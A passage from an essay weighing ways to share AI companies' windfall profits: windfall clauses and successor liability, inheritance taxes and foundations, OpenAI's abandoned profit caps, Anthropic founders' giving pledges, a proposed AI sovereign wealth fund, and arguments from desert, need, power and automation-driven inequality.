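A distributor would find the first three exceptions difficult to use. A buyer that wants to escape a windfall clause won't agree to take it on. Delaware courts treat a deal as a merger in all but name only if the seller transfers all its assets, the buyer pays in shares issued directly to the seller's shareholders, and the buyer agrees to assume all the seller's debts. The buyer can therefore avoid this exception by declining the debts.

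Continuation is also a narrow exception. Artesian had hired Meridian's employees, acquired the right to use its name, rented its offices and signed its owner to a ten-year consulting agreement. The judge still found no continuation, because the two firms had different owners and both continued to exist. A company could presumably hire a developer's researchers and buy its model on similar terms without inheriting its promise. The small buyer in the share swap would find it harder to avoid the promise because its owners would be almost the same as the developer's, but the exception might still not apply if the developer remained a separate company.

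According to Business Law Today's *The Muddy Bog That Is Successor Liability*, courts can use the exceptions to pass on ordinary contract debts as well as injury claims. Most states, including New York, recognise all four exceptions, but Texas has abolished those for continuation and de facto mergers.

English law gives a distributor little help against a buyer who acted honestly. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* explains that a court won't order a developer to keep a promise if that would mean breaking a contract with an honest third party. In the share swap, the distributor would have to prove what the division was worth on the day of the sale, that this was enough to trigger the clause, that the developer broke its promise deliberately or carelessly, and that the buyer acted in bad faith. English courts do disregard sham companies set up to escape an obligation, but they wouldn't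 treat a real buyer with its own business as one.

The distributor could still claim damages from the developer, but the amount would depend on how likely the judge thought a windfall had been. Suppose the donations would have been worth $200 billion, and the chance of a windfall was 5% when the developer sold the model. A judge who accepts that estimate might award $10 billion, while one who regards a windfall as "remote speculation" would award nothing. Bridge suggests leaving the estimate to experts whom both sides choose in advance, though he expects a developer to insist on sceptics.

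He also discusses terms that would make a sale harder to hide or complete. A developer could promise to give the distributor a day's notice before transferring a model for shares, which would leave time to ask a court to stop the deal. Or the contract could make the distributor part-owner of the model through a trust, so that its claim might follow the model to a buyer. With a trust, the parties would have to agree which of the developer's models would produce the windfall, and they might not know until it was too late.

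Giving the distributor shares in the developer avoids much of this. A distributor with 10% of the shares would receive a tenth of every dividend and a tenth of the buyer's shares in the share swap, without having to prove bad faith. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a version in which the developer issues shares to a non-profit once its own profits or market value pass a set level. But in the share swap, the developer sells the division before reaching that level. To cover that case, the developer would have to issue the shares when it signs. Because 10% of a company is a large gift even if no windfall ever comes, the developer would lose the main attraction of a windfall clause, its low cost at the start.

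### Owners that never die

An inheritance tax applies when a person dies, so it doesn't reach foundations, pension funds or AI developers. A developer could keep its profits for two hundred years without anyone inheriting them from it.

An inheritance tax would still reach some of those profits indirectly. When a developer keeps its profits, its shares become more valuable, so the founder's daughter has more to leave and her estate may owe more tax. The tax misses retained profits only to the extent that the shares belong to owners that never die, such as the pension fund and the foundation, which together hold 60% of the shares the founder once owned.

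A founder could put all her shares beyond the tax in this way. O'Keefe and colleagues describe industrial foundations, which are non-profit organisations that own a controlling stake in a business. These commonly use their dividends for charity but don't need a charitable purpose. If the founder gives her whole $10 billion to one, she makes a first transfer, but no second transfer need ever follow, because neither the developer nor the foundation that owns it would die.

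A government could tax a foundation once a generation, as if it had died and left everything to a successor. A 40% charge every thirty years would take about the same share of its wealth as a yearly tax of 1.7%. A fair argument for the charge is that the foundation received the founder's fortune and didn't create it, and after thirty years the people in charge may never have met her. Nozick's worry about wealth that passes to strangers applies to them at least as well as to a great-grandson. The argument against it is that a charity may already be spending the money on the public, so the charge could take money from malaria nets to pay for roads.

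The same charge would make little sense for the developer itself. Nobody gave the developer its profits, so an argument against second transfers doesn't apply to it. Anyone who wants a share of retained profits needs to tax them as profits or rely on a windfall clause. The clause suits this purpose because the company owes its donation for the year in which it makes the profit, whether it keeps the rest or pays it to shareholders. One of O'Keefe and colleagues' variants would lose this advantage. It caps the total dividends each share can ever pay and sends anything above the cap to the distributor, so a developer could postpone the donations for ever by not paying dividends.

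Foundation grants raise a further problem for the view that recipients shouldn't pass on what they received. A foundation receives money and gives it away, and so does a body that distributes funds under a windfall clause. A literal ban on second transfers would prevent that body from giving out the funds.

The usual solution is to exempt charities. The reason is that a distributor with a contractual duty to spend the money on vaccines, for example, is carrying out the developer's gift rather than making a new one, much as an executor does when handing over the legacies in a will. This reasoning fits a distributor with a clear purpose and someone to enforce it, and O'Keefe and colleagues propose both legal duties for the people in charge and a right for outside parties to sue them. It fits a family foundation less well if the trustees are the founder's grandchildren and may support whatever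 they like. They have most of an heir's freedom to give, but the exemption spares them the limit that would apply to an heir.

A donation under a windfall clause may not be a gift when the developer makes it. Under Munzer's definition, a transfer isn't gratuitous if the law requires it, so a developer that has signed the clause is paying a debt. If the developer gave anything away, it did so years earlier, when it signed a promise it expected to cost very little.

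### Whether passive shareholders are creators

The distinction between creators and recipients leaves out most people who own shares. Suppose the $20,000 of the founder's shares that the nurse bought with her wages grow to $200,000. She isn't a recipient, because she paid for them. But she did nothing to build the AI system, so it is odd to say that she created the $180,000 she has gained.

Some shareholders have a better claim than others. An investor who buys new shares gives the developer money for computers and salaries. The nurse bought existing shares, so her money went to the founder, not the developer. She did contribute indirectly, since early investors put money into new companies partly because they expect to sell to people like her later. But that contribution is small, and thousands of other buyers could have made it.

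Under Nozick's rule the nurse may leave the whole $200,000 to her children, because she inherited none of it. The rule is sensible for a nurse, but it doesn't show that she created the money. The founder's daughter can use the same reasoning, since her shares grew from $4 billion to $12 billion through the work of the same engineers. If the nurse's gain counts as her own, it is hard to see why the daughter's $8 billion gain should not.

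One difference is that the nurse risked money she had earned, while the daughter risked money her mother had given her. If the shares had become worthless, the nurse would have lost months of wages, and the daughter would have been no worse off than if she had inherited nothing. The nurse's sacrifice may be a reason to treat her more generously, but it would apply equally if she had bought shares in a supermarket.

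If passive shareholders aren't creators, founders may not have created all of their wealth either. Suppose a founder leaves her company at forty with shares worth $1 billion and plays no further part in it. When she dies at eighty-five, they are worth $10 billion. She may deserve some credit for the later growth, since she chose the first staff and the original design, but other people did the work for those forty-five years. If growth without work isn't creation, she created perhaps a tenth of what she leaves, and her position for the rest is much the same as the nurse's. A rule that exempts creators would then have to separate each founder's working years from her retirement, and it could not exempt a whole estate just because its owner once started a company.

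A lawmaker could avoid these difficulties by exempting everyone who didn't inherit, as Nozick's rule does. But supporters could no longer defend the rule by saying that people should control what they have made. Their argument would be closer to a claim of entitlement than of desert.

Many people who helped create the wealth own no shares, including the taxpayers who paid for research and the writers whose text trained the models. O'Keefe and colleagues think it reasonable for the public to recover some of its investment, but *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) points out that the contributors live in many different countries. The country where a developer is headquartered may be able to collect the tax, but that doesn't give it the only legitimate claim to the money.

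Inheritance taxes have the same limitation. When the founder's daughter dies, the tax on her $12 billion will go to whichever country can tax her estate or her son, even if most of the people whose work trained the model live elsewhere.

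## Pledges, levies and the reasons that do not rest on desert

A company that signs a windfall clause can help people in any country, because it is giving money away and can choose who receives it. This is consistent with arguments from earning. If people who do good work deserve a power to give, a developer that promises part of its profits to strangers is using that power. Nozick's theory also allows the promise, because the developer makes it voluntarily.

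But people who have the power to give can also choose not to. A programmer who deserves her fee may donate it to a hospice or spend it on a boat. Desert can therefore show that a developer may sign a windfall clause, but not that it should. Even if a founder has far more than she deserves, that alone doesn't mean she owes the excess to a distributor, because the distributor hasn't earned it either.

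### Directors who promise shareholders' money

If a founder owns her whole company, a promise of this kind is her own gift. In a large company, the directors sign the promise but the shareholders bear its cost. Suppose a developer worth $500 billion signs a clause with an expected cost of $5 billion. If nothing else changes, its shares lose 1% of their value, and a nurse who holds $20,000 of them loses $200. She can't avoid the loss by selling, because buyers will now offer only $19,800. Someone who buys at that price loses nothing from the promise, so the cost falls on the people who held shares on the day of signing, including any who opposed it.

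O'Keefe and colleagues expect signing to bring a company goodwill, which complicates the view that the promise is a gift. If the goodwill is worth $5 billion, the same amount the pledge costs shareholders, the shares don't fall, and the shareholders have bought the goodwill at a fair price. The legal case for signing rests partly on that goodwill, so a stronger legal case makes the promise look less like a gift.

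If the goodwill is worth less than the promise costs, it matters whether the shareholders agreed. Shareholders accept that directors will make many decisions for them, including some about charity. But a shareholder who accepts that a company gives away 1% of its earnings hasn't obviously accepted a promise to give away a fifth or a half of a windfall. She also loses the choice of recipient, which is much of the value of being able to give. The nurse might have preferred to give the money to her children. An engineer who took stock options as part of her pay has a stronger claim than the nurse because she helped to build the system, but options usually carry no vote.

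The developer could offer to buy out any shareholder who objects, at the share price from before the signing. If the holders of a tenth of the shares accepted, it would pay $50 billion for shares worth $49.5 billion after the signing, a cost of $500 million. Making the promise before taking any outside money would be cheaper, because every later investor would know the terms.

### OpenAI's cap on returns

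OpenAI did roughly this in 2019, when it set up a company that could raise money from investors under the control of its original nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Each investor's returns were subject to a limit negotiated in advance. First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would belong to the nonprofit. Employees had caps too. All investors and employees signed an agreement that OpenAI's mission came first, even if that meant losing their whole stake.

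The investors knowingly bought a limited right, so they never owned the excess and weren't giving it away. OpenAI described the multiple as "commensurate with the risks", and it would have made the bet fair if the chance of success was one in a hundred.

The caps didn't last. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post, cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, though OpenAI hadn't acknowledged the change. At that rate, a cap of 100 times would pass 600 times in ten years and 3,800 times in twenty. OpenAI then dropped the caps altogether. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a May letter (OpenAI, 2025) that they had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can.) Everyone would hold ordinary stock instead.

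OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's board chair, Taylor (2025), valued the stake of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, at about $130 billion. Taylor said the Foundation would start with a $25 billion commitment to health and to making society more resilient to AI, and would get more shares if the company reached a certain valuation. Microsoft received 27%, worth around $135 billion according to Fortune (2025), which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion and that the Foundation held about 26%.

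Whether the nonprofit gained depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for simplicity, that investors and employees could together have taken $1 trillion before reaching their caps, and that the nonprofit would have received only what was left. The table ignores the Foundation's possible extra shares.

| Total that OpenAI eventually pays out | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with 26% of the shares |
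|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The nonprofit does better with shares than under the old profit caps if OpenAI is merely one of the most valuable companies in history, and much worse if it earns the sort of windfall the caps were meant for. Altman justifies the change by saying that such a windfall has become less likely. That is plausible, but it is a weak reason for removing a cap, because a cap that investors never reach costs them nothing. Investors evidently cared about the change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reports that SoftBank could have cut a $30 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had kept the old structure.

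If OpenAI had kept the caps, investors who had accepted them could not have complained that they deserved or were entitled to more. The nonprofit had a claim to the profits above the caps, but its board also controlled the company, so the same people were on both sides of the promise. Officials in California and Delaware questioned the plan to remove the caps for nearly a year and obtained several changes. The nonprofit was meant to benefit all of humanity, but nobody could ask all of humanity whether 26% of the shares was a good price for those profits. A windfall clause would be harder to undo if the distributor had a separate board and no power to release the developer from its promise.

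### What Anthropic's founders have pledged

Founders who give away their own shares avoid the problem of spending other people's money. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that he and the other co-founders of Anthropic had all pledged to donate 80% of their wealth. He thinks wealthy people have an obligation to help with the disruption AI causes.

Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026. Each of its seven co-founders held about 240 million shares, according to the company filing cited in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the listing price of $83, their combined holdings were worth about $139 billion. The co-founders' pledge to give away 80 per cent was therefore worth about $112 billion, the figure given in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard,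 2026). Less than four weeks earlier, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) had calculated the pledge's value at the last private share price.

The pledges are much weaker than a windfall clause in one respect, because they are not legally binding. Canelakes (2026) takes the title *'Voluntary, revocable'* from the pledges' fine print, and Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*, adds that the founders have yet to settle the timing, amounts and recipients. If they do give, their donations will be gratuitous transfers in Munzer's sense. A founder who died before donating anything would leave shares worth about $20 billion, and the pledge wouldn't oblige the heirs to give any of them away. Even a founder who kept the pledge in full would have about $4 billion left to bequeath.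 Both bequests would be first transfers, so a Rignano tax with a zero rate on creators would exempt them.

Anthropic itself is also putting about 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, at the expense of everyone who held shares when it made that decision. Investors who bought at the listing could factor the plan into the price they paid. Anthropic matches employees' donations of shares as well, at up to three to one. An employee who gives $1 million of shares can direct as much as $4 million to a cause, with the other shareholders paying for up to $3 million of it. The match was part of what Anthropic offered its staff, so some employees may have earned it by their work, but they are still directing other shareholders' money.

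### A tax paid in shares

A government that doesn't want to wait for gifts can tax the companies. In June 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would take half the shares of the largest American AI companies for the public. According to the official summary, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the tax would apply once to each company with at least $200 million a year in AI-related sales, and shareholders would lose shares in proportion to their holdings. Companies with other businesses would have to split them off, so that the public owned only the AI part. A younger company would pay the tax when it reached the threshold.

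A public fund would hold the shares. The president would nominate, and the Senate would confirm, a seven-member commission to vote them. Sanders wants the commission to block decisions that would hurt the public, such as those that would destroy many jobs. Each year the fund would pay out 5% of its value. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a press release from his office, estimates the fund at $7 trillion and the first payment at more than $1,000 for everyone in America.

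Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, which is only just enough for $1,000 each and would leave almost nothing for health care and housing, which the bill also mentions. The fund might not receive that much, either. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) explains that the fund couldn't sell its shares and would rely on dividends. Since private shareholders would own the other half, the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year for the fund to receive $350 billion. NVIDIA's dividends and buybacks came to $41.1 billion in its last full financial year, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies don't yet make a profit.

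The threshold causes another problem, which the brackets of the illustrative windfall clause avoid. Shareholders of a company with AI sales of $199 million keep all their shares, while those of a company with sales of $200 million lose half. Investors in a new company would expect this loss. If they would otherwise pay $20 million for a tenth of the company, they might offer only $10 million, knowing that they would end up with a twentieth. Each company would pay the tax only once, but the tax would discourage investment in every new company that hoped to grow.

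The Center Square, an American news service, quotes analysts who expect the bill to drive AI companies abroad. The bill would still tax a company that moved if its managers or most of its shareholders stayed the same, but it would do less to stop new founders from starting companies in other countries.

Roll Call thought the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress, but rival proposals have come from unexpected sources. OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI, and Anthropic has proposed national funds with stakes in AI. In June, Amodei suggested that taxes on AI companies or on capital gains could pay for a basic income, and President Trump said that companies might give "pieces" of themselves to the public. In 2025, Trump had already ordered two departments to draft plans for a national fund. These proposals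 differ greatly, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has asked the government to take half its shares.

Supporters often compare such funds with Norway's, which holds more than $390,000 for each citizen (Zuckerman 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). Norway's fund invests oil revenue, and the oil was a national resource before anyone drilled for it, so the state didn't need to take shares from the people who had built a company. The comparison works for AI only if the public already has a claim to what the companies made.

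### Why earning is no help to the levy

The Sanders tax falls first on the people whom Munzer and Nozick protect most. A founder with $10 billion in shares would lose $5 billion at once, before she had given any of it away. Under Nozick's subtraction rule, she could have left all $10 billion to her daughter. The case against heirs doesn't support taking half of it from the founder herself. If she left the remaining $5 billion to her daughter, the Sanders bill wouldn't tax the bequest or anything the daughter later passed on.

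Sanders defends the tax by arguing that other people did much of the work. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a newspaper article from before the bill, he says that AI "is built on the collective knowledge of humanity". This repeats the argument from inherited knowledge and adds the claims of the people whose writing trained the models. It doesn't explain why their share should be 50% instead of 5% or 90%. It also doesn't match who would be paid. A Brazilian novelist whose books trained a model would receive nothing, while an American who had never published a word would receive $1,000.

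Desert isn't a decisive objection to the tax, though. Munzer ranks it below utility and efficiency and below justice and equality. And if the founder deserves $200 million for her work, a tax that leaves her with $5 billion takes nothing she deserves. The nurse with $20,000 of shares has a better complaint, because she bought them with her wages and would lose $10,000. A flat-rate tax is hardest to justify to the smallest shareholders, so a government that cared about earning would exempt them.

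A follower of Nozick's earlier theory will still object on the founder's behalf, because in that theory her entitlement doesn't depend on what she deserves. To answer, a supporter of the tax must either show that part of the wealth was never hers or give a reason that outweighs her claim.

### Need and its limits

The most obvious reason for sharing is that money does more good for people who have little. If, as is commonly assumed, each doubling of a person's income does about as much good as the last, then an extra $1,000 helps someone who lives on $1,000 a year as much as an extra $1 million helps someone who lives on $1 million. This argument doesn't depend on who built the AI system, and it would apply just as well if a founder deserved every dollar.

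Taken by itself, the argument that the money would do more good for the poor applies to almost everyone. A nurse who earns $60,000 could double the incomes of thirty very poor people by giving away half her salary, and most people think she may decline. The argument also doesn't depend on AI, since a fortune made from shampoo would do as much good. A windfall is different mainly because taking part of it may do less harm. If a developer would have built its system for a reward of $500 billion, a tax on profits beyond that needn't discourage the work. But that figure is hard to know beforehand, and a government that guesses too low may prevent the system from being built.

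The argument is also a poor justification for the Sanders payments. The same $350 billion that would give each American $1,000 could double the incomes of 350 million people who live on $1,000 a year. Equal payments to all Americans would also go to the billionaires whose shares funded them.

O'Keefe and colleagues note that voters of all parties are more willing to help people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. They are especially worried about people who become unemployable because AI can do every job they could retrain for. Amodei has predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years.

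Suppose a translator who trained for ten years loses her work to an AI system. A coal miner whose pit closes because gas has become cheaper is just as blameless and needs help just as much. Fairness suggests that the government should help everyone who can't find work, whatever the cause, with AI profits as one source of the money. The translator may also lose her job years before any windfall. A developer could put a million translators out of work while earning less than $118 billion a year, and it would owe nothing under the illustrative clause. A clause can help after an extreme success, but it is a bad substitute for unemployment insurance.

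### Power and risk

Amodei is more worried about what concentrated wealth does to politics. John D. Rockefeller's oil fortune was about 2% of American output, which would be about $600 billion today, and Elon Musk had more than that by January 2026. Amodei thinks some people could be worth trillions if AI companies and their suppliers took in $3 trillion a year. He adds that ordinary citizens have influence partly because the economy needs their work, and they may lose that influence if it no longer does. The economist Paul Krugman, in *Will our Hyper-Gilded Age Usher in Genuine Populism?*, likewise treats the political power of the very rich as more serious than their lack of generosity.

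If power is the problem, gifts may not solve it. A founder who donates 80% of her shares to a foundation she runs may keep all her votes in the company. A windfall clause takes some of the company's profits but leaves its owners in control, and the organisation that distributes the money becomes powerful too. A founder who pays the Sanders tax still has enough money to buy influence, for example by buying several newspapers.

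The Sanders bill does at least move half the votes, but it gives them to seven people whom politicians choose, which is a concern in a country where a president may want to reward loyal companies. Zuckerman suggests that a public fund could end up protecting AI companies from regulation and competition. Suppose a regulator wants to delay a model for six months of safety tests, and the delay would cut the fund's value by a tenth. If dividends fell as a result, each voter's annual payment would drop by $100, and voters would complain to politicians. Sanders thinks public votes would make it easier to stop a dangerous project, and they might, but the payments would also give voters a reason to let it continue.

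AI companies also expose people to risks they never accepted. When OpenAI announced its capped-profit company, it listed the risks of malicious users, machines that pursue badly specified goals, and an economy that grows without improving human lives. A farmer in Kenya who owns no shares bears some of these risks, so it seems unfair for the owners to keep all the gains.

But a share of the profits pays her most when things go well. If an AI system causes a disaster that bankrupts its developer, her share is worthless when she needs it most. Requiring developers to buy insurance would protect her better, at least against disasters small enough to insure. Some risks are also unacceptable at any price a developer could pay. Few people would accept $1,000 a year from a company in exchange for a one-in-a-hundred chance that everyone dies.

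### People in other countries

The Kenyan farmer can't vote in American elections, and an American tax would probably do little for her. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that taxes mostly benefit citizens of the country that collects them, which they see as one reason for a clause that could direct money to wherever it does the most good. AI may also hurt poor countries in particular. Many countries have grown richer by selling goods made with cheap labour, which will no longer work if machines become cheaper than that labour.

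A government is free to spend its tax revenue abroad, but governments of rich countries spend most of their money at home, and voters usually want them to. If the $350 billion a year from the Sanders fund were split equally among everyone in the world, each person would receive about $43 a year.

A different weakness of the clause is that nobody elects the distributor. A health minister in Kenya might reasonably object if an organisation in California decided which Kenyan diseases mattered most. O'Keefe and colleagues say a distributor needs political legitimacy but offer only preliminary suggestions for achieving it. The farmer could receive a private gift without being asked what she wants, but if the money were raised through an American tax, Americans would vote on how to use it and none would reach her.

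### Inherited capital when machines do the work

These reasons for sharing may become much more important if AI can do nearly all work. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that inherited wealth would then almost entirely determine who is rich.

Trammell and Patel start from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because capital needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated hammers, the return on each fell and wages rose. If robots can use the hammers, this correction stops. Owners can keep adding robots without running short of workers, and nearly all income eventually goes to the owners.

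Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and probably well above 0.9 for share ownership. They think income inequality after full automation could settle at about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

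If people save at different rates, the gap in their wealth keeps growing. Suppose two families each start with $1 million, but one spends more, so its capital grows at 3% a year while the other's grows at 5%. After a century, the first has about $19 million and the second about $132 million. Today a child of the first family might catch up by founding a company. In a fully automated economy, Trammell and Patel expect the entrepreneurs to be machines that somebody already owns. A child's wealth would then depend on how much the parents had and how much of it they passed on, and a family that spent its capital could never earn it back.

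They recommend a progressive tax on capital, with especially heavy taxes on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones. Their reason for singling out inheritances is that a tax on bequests should discourage saving less than a tax on the capital of the living. People seem to care less about what they leave their heirs than about what they will spend themselves, and about half of what they leave is left by accident, as Batchelder also concluded. They do not argue that heirs are less deserving than other owners, because in such an economy, they say, hardly anyone's income depends on merit.

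Full automation would also make Nozick's rule almost useless unless the rule treated growth as inherited. An inheritance of 100 that grows at 30% a year becomes about 262,000 in thirty years, and a founder's daughter who never worked could pass on nearly all of it. The founder would be among the last people to earn a fortune by working, and the founder's descendants could go on passing it down almost untaxed indefinitely.

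Taxing capital would be difficult because owners can move it abroad. Trammell and Patel give the example of an investor who has equal amounts in two countries, one of which then raises its tax. If she puts all her new investment in the other country, she will have twice as much there in around a decade at a 5% return, or in a year at a 100% return. They conclude that governments would have to coordinate their taxes, but they aren't confident that governments would manage it.

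A commenter on the essay doubts that the heirs would keep the money. On this view, AI systems would know so much more than people do about new kinds of capital that they would come to own most of it, and the human share would fall towards zero. If so, a tax on human heirs would miss most of the wealth.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that the owners' share of income could rise to 60% or 70% but doubts that it would reach 100%. Workers' share would disappear only if machines could replace people perfectly in every task, or if the return on capital stayed high enough to attract more saving forever, however much capital there was. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet because it makes last year's machines obsolete, and investors want compensation for that loss.

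Albrecht argues that taxes on capital hurt workers as long as production still needs their labor. If savers want a 5% return after tax, a 50% tax on returns means nobody buys a machine unless it earns 10%. Workers then have fewer machines to work with and earn less. Trammell and Patel admit that their tax would slow growth, but they think limiting inequality would be worth it. They may be right once nobody lives on wages, but that is a poor reason to impose the tax while most people still do. Albrecht's objection is weaker against a tax on large inheritances if people leave much of their wealth by accident.
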